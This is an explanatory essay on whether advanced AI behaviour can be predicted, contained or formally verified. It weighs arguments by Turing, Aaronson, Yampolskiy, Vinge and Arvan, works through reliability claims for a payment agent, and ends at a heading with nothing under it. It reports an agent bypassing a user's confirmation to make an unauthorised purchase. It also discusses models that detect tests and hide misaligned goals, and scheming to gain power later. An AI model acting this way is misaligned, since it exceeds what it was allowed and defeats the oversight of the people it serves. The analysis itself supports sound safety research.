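# Predicting the Behaviour of Advanced AI: Design Complexity, Measurement Limits, Containment and Formal Verification

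## The argument that advanced AI is unpredictable in practice

The predictability of an AI system is the degree to which people can correctly say in advance what it will do. Engineers rely on predictability when they certify a bridge or flight software. Some writers on AI safety doubt that very capable AI systems will ever be predictable. They argue that such systems result from so many decisions, and are so sensitive to details nobody can measure, that no forecast of their behaviour will hold. They think attempts to contain these systems or prove them safe will fail for the same reason. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, call this the prediction problem. They consider it more fundamental than the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) and think it may have no solution.

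### Making and running a language model

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a model's vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

The program is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions with simple functions in between. Its architecture is the layout of that chain. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 design with many layers, each of which mixes information between positions in the text and then transforms each position separately.

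The network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, sometimes trillions, and nobody picks them by hand. They start at random values. A training program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of text and checks how much probability the network gave to each token that came next. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have given those tokens more probability, adjusts all the weights a small step accordingly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on rewards, which may come from human raters, other models or automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. They then normally freeze the weights and put the model into service.

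In use, the network produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature setting. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to about 0.87, and it approaches 1 as T approaches zero. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand draws, and each draw becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

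On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of that text as commands, such as to search the web, run code or send an email. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent's outputs therefore change its surroundings, which supply its next inputs, and this loop can run for days.

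### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. A language model that uses random draws can still be deterministic, because the random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that an observer cannot normally tell a machine with a truly random element from one whose choices depend on the digits of π.

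Digital computers are what Turing called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another according to a table. Turing's smallest example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. Three positions and two lever settings make a table of six entries, and anyone who has the table, the starting position and the future lever settings can work out where the wheel will be at any later time. The same reasoning applies to the Manchester computer of 1950, but its table would be much larger because it had about 2^165,000 possible states.

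Turing wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency," mainly because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and taken risks. He attributed the view that a machine can never surprise anyone to the false assumption that a person who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Someone can know every rule and number in a deterministic system and still not know what it will do, because they have not worked it out.

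Prediction is harder for an observer who doesn't know the rules. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester machine, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone who had the program could have computed every reply. Whether a system is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it and what information they have.

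It also matters whether a system is unpredictable in principle or only in practice. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), a computer scientist's long essay on physics and free will, counts a system as predictable if any technology allowed by the laws of physics could learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do, even if nobody could build that technology within the next thousand years. (Probabilities are well calibrated if, say, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) A system meets the much weaker standard of practical unpredictability if nobody will have the measurements, computing power and time to predict it, even though prediction is possible in principle.

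Aaronson's standard requires probabilities, not certainties. A radioactive atom is not deterministic, yet physicists can calculate its chance of decaying in the next hour very precisely. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that uses the best measurements physics allows to calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on some date next year. One extra butterfly might decide whether the storm comes, but it would probably hardly change the 23%.

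### The five steps

The argument against predicting advanced AI, put in order, goes like this:

1. A capable AI system results from very many interacting design choices: decisions about its architecture, training data, training settings, instructions and so on.
2. People can measure the system's state and its surroundings only to finite precision.
3. Small differences in either can change its behaviour greatly.
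4. So nobody can predict its behaviour in practice.
5. Containment (limiting what the system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do) and formal verification (mathematical proof that the system, as described by a model of it, meets a stated requirement) need such prediction. So they fail.

This is a reconstruction. The parts come from different authors, several of whom were arguing about something else.

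Turing made an early point similar to the one about design choices. He wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental. This fairly describes how AI systems are trained. But a system with a complicated history can still behave fairly regularly, and Turing drew a milder conclusion. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

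*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the standard argument from measurement limits. Every measuring device has finite precision, every numerical method has some error, and no system is fully isolated from outside forces. In a chaotic system, which is deterministic but amplifies small differences exponentially, those errors eventually make the forecast useless. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example. After a few bounces, no player can plan the ball's path, however intelligent the player. This argument is about what a superintelligent machine could predict about the world. Applying it to predictions about the machine requires also showing that the machine itself amplifies small differences and that people cannot measure its state exactly.

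*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) supports the first of these additions, stating that small changes to the input of a deep neural network may produce "chaotic changes in output" and so make verification harder. The same passage wrongly contrasts such networks with deterministic software. A neural network with a fixed seed is deterministic software, apart from some rounding effects. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible for most ordinary software. For example, a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs.

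In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy reaches the conclusion about prediction differently, through a short proof about systems smarter than any person, and infers that some standard safety tools will not work on them. He grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He concludes that AI will never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer, which is much weaker than the last of the five steps. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes Gerwin Klein, who works on formal verification, as saying of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour that "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". Klein's remark is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a given system's behaviour is unexpected in ways that matter for safety or only in its details.

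In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base their argument about containment on a theorem from the theory of computation. Whether an arbitrary program will harm people is undecidable, meaning that no single program gives the right answer in every case. They add that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, which in their view rules it out for a superintelligence. Their argument concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't depend on how accurate measurements are or how many design choices went into the system.

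Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* comes closest to stating the whole argument. It defines complete control as full predictability of an AI system's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and calls it unattainable on logical, philosophical, mathematical and computational grounds. Under this definition, any unpredictability means that control is incomplete. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly build prediction into their definition of containment, counting a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room would fail that test because it also stops harmless actions. If containment means only limiting what the system can reach, prediction is no longer part of the definition, and anyone who thinks containment still fails needs a further reason.

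### What people can read exactly

The premise about finite precision applies much better to the atmosphere than to the inside of a computer. A weight is a number stored in a fixed number of bits, often 16. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, and its developer can read every bit, copy the file and confirm with a routine check that the copy matches. There are no further digits for a finer instrument to reveal. The same is true of the seed, the instructions and the text processed so far. A developer who has kept all of these can restart the model from an earlier moment, or run a thousand copies whose inputs differ by one word and compare the results.

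AI Impacts regards the weather as impossible to predict in detail more than ten days ahead, and brains may be even harder to predict. According to the same page, the characteristic time over which chaos in neurons makes errors grow is typically less than a second. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would therefore diverge from the original within about a second. Aaronson is more cautious. Programs on standard digital computers can be copied perfectly, but Aaronson treats it as an open question for neuroscience whether brains can be copied well enough. A brain might depend on details so fine that measuring them changes them, since quantum mechanics forbids any procedure that duplicates an arbitrary unknown quantum state, or a scan at a coarser scale might be enough.

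Turing saw the practical value of discrete states. He wrote that, in the universe at large, shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer's states are far enough apart that someone slightly wrong about a voltage can still tell which state the machine is in, and the error does not grow. This applies only to errors too small to change a digit. Similar inputs can still lead to dissimilar outputs, and Turing's own number program would have been easy to guess if they never did.

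Aaronson uses a thought experiment to illustrate how uncertainty about an AI's behaviour can come from its environment rather than its program. An AI program runs on a fully deterministic computer, but when two options look about equally good, it breaks the tie with readings from motion sensors in a gerbil's box. Nobody can predict what the gerbil will do, but it is easy to disconnect, and without it anyone with a copy of the program could work out the AI's responses. Aaronson therefore counts the gerbil as part of the AI's environment, along with the questions people send over the internet. A deployed agent has many similar sources of unpredictability, including its users, the web pages it opens and the other programs it interacts with.

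For a digital system, then, limits of measurement apply mainly to things other than the stored numbers. Cameras and sensors report an agent's surroundings with limited precision. Future inputs, such as next month's emails, cannot be measured at all because they do not exist yet. The hardware also adds a small uncertainty. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds each result, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition. Chips that split the work among thousands of units do not always add in the same order. Finally, people learn about a system's behaviour from a finite number of observations, made with whatever tests they have. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Such tools would improve these observations, but they could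 not measure future inputs.

Having the exact weights also gives developers only limited help in predicting a model's behaviour. Outsiders who use a model through a company's website see only its replies, like the people Turing challenged. Developers have the weights too, but a person cannot work out from reading 70 billion numbers how the model will respond to a given request, so the usual way to find out is to run it. This takes little compute for a single request. But for an agent that will spend a week among people who react to what it does, developers would also have to reproduce those people's reactions.

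## Stating what has to be predicted

Calling an AI agent unpredictable means little without saying what has to be predicted. Its developers could not predict every email it will send next week without also predicting what people will write to it. But they can predict that it will send nothing outside the company if they know that the mail server blocks outside addresses.

Writers on AI use "predictability" in quite different senses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies it to AI progress, which keeps surprising forecasters. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They failed to predict how good future systems would be, which has little bearing on whether anyone can predict what a finished system will do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,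 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed.

### Actions, outcomes, frequencies and limits

Suppose a beginner plays chess against a strong program. The beginner could try to predict:

- the program's exact actions, such as its next move
- the outcome, meaning who wins
- the frequency of some kind of behaviour, such as how often the program opens with the king's pawn
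- a limit that the program never crosses.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives an example of a limit on a program's behaviour. A beginner playing chess against a program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows, without any skill at chess, that it won't reach out and upset the board.

Anyone who knew every move of both players in advance would know the other things too, but the reverse does not hold. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses, since there are 2^1000 possibilities, but the number of heads will be between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time.

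Rabanser and colleagues measure several of these things separately by running an agent many times on the same task. If it succeeds in a share p of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1. They also compare how often each type of action occurs and in what order. Suppose an agent succeeds in two runs, but searches, reads and writes in the first, and reads, searches and writes in the second. The frequencies match, but turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the pair scores 1/3 for order.

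### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
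3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is, so the supposition was false.

This works only if the person predicts unaided. Someone with a copy of the system could run it on the same inputs and announce each decision before the original makes it. This wouldn't make them a genius, just as owning a calculator doesn't make someone good at arithmetic. The person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, but that doesn't contradict the definition, which compares the superintelligence with people who don't have a copy of it.

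Extra time would also help with prediction. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, by doing all its calculations on paper. This is correct but impractical. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a second without sleeping would need over six years to reproduce one second of its search. The article itself only denies that people can predict the moves "without machine aid".

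A copy of a system does not show what inputs the system will receive later. If the system is dangerous, the copy may be too, so its owners have to run it somewhere it can do no harm.

The proof also doesn't establish how many decisions a person can predict. Someone who predicts 99 out of 100 correctly may still be less intelligent than the system, since the one they missed may be the one that required greater intelligence. In simple domains, people can predict every decision. *On Controllability of AI* concentrates on self-improving superintelligence as the likely worst case, but it grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it fully. A system can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches among options that humans handle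 badly.

The proof shows that no unaided person can correctly predict every decision of a system smarter than any person. This matters for safety only if safety depends on predicting every decision.

Yampolskiy accepts part of this and allows for statistical prediction. He writes that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they predict physical processes without following each atom. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a simple rule. For some automata, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the details.

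He still worries because many paths lead to any goal, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. A system that reliably reaches its goal may do a lot of damage on the way, which is a good reason not to settle for predicting outcomes. But we can try to predict how often the system will cause such damage, or whether it can, without predicting its path.

### Knowing who will win

Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. This resembles the conclusion of Yampolskiy's proof. Arbital argues that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Yet people can be confident that a strong program will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies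 Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, makes the same point about the current chess program Stockfish 17, whose human opponents can't predict its moves but can easily predict the winner.

The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains how both beliefs can be reasonable, using an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. On every turn, RandomBlue picks its move at random using the opponent's probabilities, so the opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

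This is possible because the opponent cannot work out where every sequence of moves leads. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something good that the opponent missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably the blunder it appears to be. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. This can hold for individual moves, but the result of the game becomes less surprising as the difference grows.

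Predicting outcomes is often harder than it is in chess, where everyone agrees what winning is and Deep Blue's programmers built in the aim of winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that nobody has comparable knowledge of the goals of the AI systems most likely to become generally intelligent. If a system's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, people must predict its behaviour before they can know its goal. If the system acquired its goal in training, its developers may be wrong about what that goal is. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze and, once it gets red paint, starts painting the ground. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they regard this as a technological fantasy.

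Their charge of circularity goes too far. Someone who has watched Stockfish win a thousand games can expect it to win the next one without reading its code. This is ordinary reasoning from past cases, and it fails when the new case differs in a relevant way, as it does once the robot has paint. The chess example shows that people can sometimes predict outcomes without predicting actions. Whether they can do so for a particular AI system depends on what they know about it.

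Vinge wrote that writers who tried to imagine the future of the world came up against "an opaque wall across the future". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, was not at all sure that this was right. Bostrom thought one could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. And since people will create these systems, he suggested, their values may come from a fairly short list, which would narrow down what the world will look like. This last prediction is the shakiest, because it assumes that the creators manage to give a system the values they intend.

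Vinge replied to several critics by restating his claim to say that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

### The self-prediction argument

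Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another argument, which targets certainty about safety. Unlike arguments from undecidability, it applies to particular systems. They define a safety-prediction algorithm as a method of predicting whether a system's behaviour will stay within some set of acceptable outcomes, and argue as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
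2. If a sufficiently intelligent system had a safety-prediction algorithm, it could use the algorithm to predict with certainty the results of its deliberations about whether to do unsafe things.
3. So there can be no such algorithm.

They support the first premise with the intuition that one can know where weighing the reasons will lead only by weighing them. The argument is firmer for an agent that looks up what an algorithm predicts it will do and then does the opposite, because every such prediction is then false. For the second premise, they argue that the algorithm would have to be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself.

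Predicting safety does not always require predicting deliberation, and the assumption that it does is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a bank's software refuses any transfer above $5,000 unless a second person approves it. An agent with access to the account may not know what it will decide, and neither may anyone else. If the software works, they can still know that no larger transfer will go through without approval. A very capable agent might find a way round the software, so somebody has to check for one, but they can do this by studying the bank's systems and what the agent can reach, without forecasting the agent's thoughts.

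Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider some possible solutions. A predictor might be more complex than the AI without being intelligent, though they call this purely speculative. Developers might also build an AI that cannot apply the algorithm to itself, but they say nobody knows how to do this. Developers can at least keep the algorithm and the weights on a machine the agent cannot reach. This is feasible for many current systems, but less certain for one much better than people at breaking into computers.

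They also concede that their argument only rules out certainty. People can often predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, they can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner. They reply that with stakes this high, a probabilistic method would need provable error margins. They also appeal to Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything controlling a system must have the same structure as the system. A predictor good enough to control a dangerous AI would then be about as dangerous itself. But the theorem concerns regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree or two without modelling the air currents, and a prediction with a stated margin of error doesn't have to be the best possible one either.

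The argument reflects their suspicion that intelligence and predictability trade off against each other. Rabanser and colleagues' results do not fit that suspicion well. Across 15 models, gains in capability came with small improvements in overall reliability, which includes consistency and calibration. However, the study used two benchmarks and did not test systems far smarter than their testers.

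### Who predicts, and how to score them

If predictions can be uncertain, people need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a framework for this. It covers only predictions of "validity indicators", which are measurable results such as whether an answer is correct or a car arrives safely.

One of its examples has six self-driving systems, A to F, that each score 62.5% on average. A's performance depends on how winding the road is and B's depends on fog, so a simple formula with one input predicts either of them well. Predicting C or D requires both inputs, and simple formulas don't work for E and F even with both. A passenger who knows the road can tell whether to trust A, but has little idea when to trust F.

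The framework defines unpredictability as the error of the best available predictor:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

V is the result to predict, a chosen time ahead, and v is its actual value. H is the history of tasks, systems, users and results that the predictor can draw on. F_b is the set of predictors that someone can build with a budget b of data, computing power and other resources, and S measures the prediction error. For a yes-or-no result, S can be the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and there is no way to tell when. The best strategy is to forecast 0.7 every time, which gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a worse score of 0.25.

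How unpredictable a system is therefore depends on the result being predicted, the information available and the budget. Yampolskiy's proof covers the case where V is the system's exact decision and the only predictors are people without tools.

The predictor can be a person, the AI system itself or a separate program. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of the last two on four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which had to put messy data into a standard format. A small separate program predicted whether each model would succeed from details of the task and the model, without running the model. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.144. The models' own confidence did slightly better, at 0.096 to 0.122, but required running them. Refusing every task to which the small program gave less than a 1% chance of success would avoid 46% of the failures and lose only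 1.5% of the correct answers. The models are old and the tasks were narrow, but a program far simpler than a model with 175 billion weights gave useful forecasts of when it would fail.

In another study that the paper describes, human judgements of difficulty predicted well where language models went wrong, but people did not use those judgements well to spot and reject errors.

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable but not safe. The framework therefore includes a validity envelope, the range of conditions in which the predictor is accurate enough and predicts that the system will perform well enough. Users can then keep the system within that range.

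Average scores are a poor guide to rare disasters. If something happens once in a million uses, a predictor that gives it zero probability has an average Brier score of 0.000001, which looks nearly perfect. A predictor that gives exactly the right probability improves on that score by only one part in a million. For rare events, it is better to state a maximum rate and test that directly.

### A form for a usable prediction

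A usable prediction about an AI system can take a form similar to the claims reliability engineers make about machines: under conditions C, during period T, the probability that the system violates property P in one use is below p. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, a period and documented evidence.

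An agent that manages a company's payments might read invoices, check them and tell the bank whom to pay. Rabanser and colleagues mention that one real agent, OpenAI's Operator, has already made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation.

The company might first ask which payments the agent will make. Nobody can say, because most of the invoices have not arrived yet, but the company does not need the full list in advance anyway. Asking whether suppliers will get their money on time is more useful, but the agent could pay them all promptly and also pay a fraudster. What the company most wants to know is how often the agent will make payments it shouldn't. It might hope for fewer than one unauthorised payment per million, which it could spell out like this:

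- Property: each payment matches, in amount and account, an invoice that a named employee has approved.
- Conditions: the present model, instructions and tools, the usual kinds of supplier, and no more forged invoices than the company receives now.
- Probability of breaking the property: below one in a million for each payment.
- Period: the next twelve months, or until someone changes the model, instructions or tools.

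The period has to end at any such change because, as Pan and colleagues note, evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one. They also warn that a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of failures without knowing how much the system has been used. Three unauthorised payments in 10,000 would be far too many, but three in ten million would be within the target.

A company that makes 10,000 payments a month makes 120,000 a year. At exactly one failure per million payments, it should expect 0.12 unauthorised payments a year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11%. A year without any would therefore be only weak evidence for the prediction, and a single bad payment would not refute it. Failures may also cluster. An agent that pays one forged invoice may pay 500 copies of it the same afternoon, so the company might want a separate prediction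 about how much it could lose in a day.

Containing the agent and proving something about it require different predictions:

| Prediction | Kind | For containment | For a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which payments the agent will make | Exact actions | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Suppliers get their money on time | Outcome | Unnecessary | Necessary only if this is the requirement |
| Fewer than one unauthorised payment per million | Frequency | Useful for harm that the limits let through | Necessary only if the requirement is a rate, which also takes assumptions about future invoices |
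| No payment above $5,000 leaves without a second person's approval | Limit | Necessary, if this is the chosen limit | Necessary, as the statement to prove |

To contain the agent, the company has to make the $5,000 limit hold whatever the agent tries. It has to predict how the bank's software and the people who give approvals will behave, and whether the agent has any other route to the money, but it doesn't need to know the agent's plans. The limit would still let through a $4,000 payment to a fraudster. For payments under the limit, the company must either rely on the predicted failure rate or have the software refuse any payment without a matching approval.

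A proof of the limit would show that, whatever instructions the agent sends, the software never releases a payment above $5,000 without a second approval on record. Nobody would have to predict which instructions the agent will send. Arbital describes a similar situation for an agent that designs its own successor. The agent must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions, so it can only reason about them in general terms, such as "for every action". However, the proof would not cover everything the company cares about. It would still hold if the agent talked an employee into approving a bad payment, because the approval on record would be valid.

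## Counting the possible designs and judging what the count shows

The argument against predicting advanced AI starts from the number of decisions behind a system. Suppose developers face 300 separate yes-or-no choices, such as whether to train on a particular website. They could make 2^300 different systems, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The weights allow far more variety. A trillion 16-bit weights have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, a number with nearly five trillion digits.

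The arithmetic is right but easy to misinterpret. Possible designs, possible situations and possible rules are different things, so a huge number of one may be irrelevant to a question about another.

### Designs, situations and rules

The number of possible designs matters for forecasting a system before it exists or searching all the alternatives for the safest, but it matters much less once developers have built one. A pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, but anyone can find out which by turning the cards over. An office building results from far more than 300 decisions, and engineers can still calculate how much weight its floors will bear.

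Testing can't cover every situation an AI might face. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and testers can only ever try a tiny fraction of them. Most ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, so this limit doesn't always prevent prediction.

A rule assigns a response to every situation, and many rules can fit the same evidence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example in which a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number from the same range. If we know only that the rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, each of the other 16 inputs has 19 possible outputs, so 19^16 rules fit the evidence, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of them turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into each other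 possible output, so counting alone gives no reason to expect one answer rather than another.

However, a given network can follow only a tiny fraction of the conceivable rules. If each of those 10^5,000 prompts had just two possible responses, there would be 2^(10^5,000) conceivable rules. A network with a fixed architecture can follow at most one rule per setting of its weights, so a trillion-weight model can follow no more than 2^(1.6 × 10^13) of them.

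### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses large numbers like these to argue that nobody can ever show an AI system to be aligned. He published the argument in the journal AI & Society and then, for a wider audience, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It has four steps:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers must infer what rule a model has learned from its outputs and from activity in its network.
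2. A model can face an endless variety of situations, and all the evidence comes from a tiny part of them.
3. For every aligned rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it too.
4. So no finite evidence can show that a model has learned an aligned rule, and misalignment is always far more probable.

The first two steps rest on scale. Arvan puts the number of possible chess moves between 10^111 and 10^123 and considers ChatGPT, with around 1.75 trillion weights, vastly more complex. But the chess example weakens his argument, because Stockfish's victories are easy to predict despite the number of possible moves. He also wrongly calls the number of possible prompts uncountable. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so any limit on their length makes their number finite. The mistake matters little, because even 10^5,000 prompts would be far too many to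 test. His stronger point is that no test has shown how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because no model has had it.

The third step adapts a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) gives a version in which an object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they imply different colours for emeralds first observed after that date. This is a case of underdetermination, in which incompatible hypotheses fit all the available evidence.

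Arvan compares two rules a model might learn. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. He argues that researchers could not determine before that date which rule a model had learned. The date has since passed without this happening, which eliminates the second rule but not similar rules with later dates.

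He concludes that safety tests can at best give an illusion of progress. He thinks the only way to get AI to behave acceptably is the way societies get people to, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

### What separates AI from emeralds

If this reasoning works, it undermines every prediction made from experience. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, applies it to gravity. Everything people have seen is consistent with gravity stopping in 2027, 2028 or any later year. The reasoning would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, because the whole history of policing fits "deterrence works until 2030" as well as "deterrence works".

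The claim that misalignment is more probable also assumes that all the rules are about equally likely. An infinite list of alternatives can have a small total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.5% and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the total is 1%. Nora Belrose made a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum to an argument that counts the goals that would lead an AI to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned so that it can gain power later. Belrose replied that the argument fails if one rejects the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to consider one more likely than another.

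Language models' performance on new questions is also evidence against equal probabilities. If training were equally likely to pick any rule that fits its examples, every response to a new prompt would be equally likely, and a model that had answered a million sums correctly would answer the next one with a random token. Language models do far better than that, so some rules must be much more likely than others.

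The usual answer is to prefer the simplest rule. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, most people guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three observations but gives 9 for 0, and it looks contrived. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) explains Goodman's reply using a simpler definition of "grue" as green until 2030 and blue afterwards. "Bleen" is the reverse. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic colour words would find "green" contrived, because they could define it only as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

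Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They also deny that past success can justify a preference for simple rules, since expecting the next problem to resemble earlier ones is itself a prediction from experience. They propose favouring short computer programs, which may draw on all the information their author already has. They prove that a rival method can predict much better than this only if its code contains extra information about the data. The theorem guarantees that no method people could realistically find would do much better than an ideal predictor of this kind, but not that the ideal predictor's predictions are true. Such a predictor would also need unlimited computing power.

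For neural networks, the question is narrower than Goodman's: which rules does training tend to produce? Researchers can study this, but the person who asked about gravity on LessWrong thinks the role of training makes matters worse. Simple explanations may be a safe bet for nature, but learning algorithms can have complicated consequences that nobody intended. That is possible, though Ebtekar and colleagues cite some evidence that training favours fairly simple rules. They describe a result about wide feedforward networks, in which information flows in one direction through broad layers. An unusually large share of the possible weight settings produce rules that a much narrower network could also follow, so even a random search among settings that fit the data tends to find such rules. Nobody yet knows whether this extends to all short programs or how it affects the training methods developers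 use.

Even a strong preference for simple rules would not exclude harmful ones. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The network might learn to identify the animal, or it might learn to do so only when that pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training photo, and a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first.

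Some conditions add more complexity to a rule than others. Picking out one minute in the next century takes about 26 bits. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, as it does in some formal versions of the preference for simplicity, a rule that switches at one particular minute is at least 50 million times less likely than the same rule without a switch. But a model that can already recognise tests would need few extra bits to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

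Arvan has an answer that applies to AI but not to emeralds. He points out that language models can detect when they are being tested and give answers they expect to satisfy the experimenters, and that the best strategy for a system with misaligned goals is to hide them. This is the strongest part of his case, but it doesn't depend on infinitely many rules, because a system could hide its goals by following one short rule, to behave well during tests.

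### Evidence from inside the network

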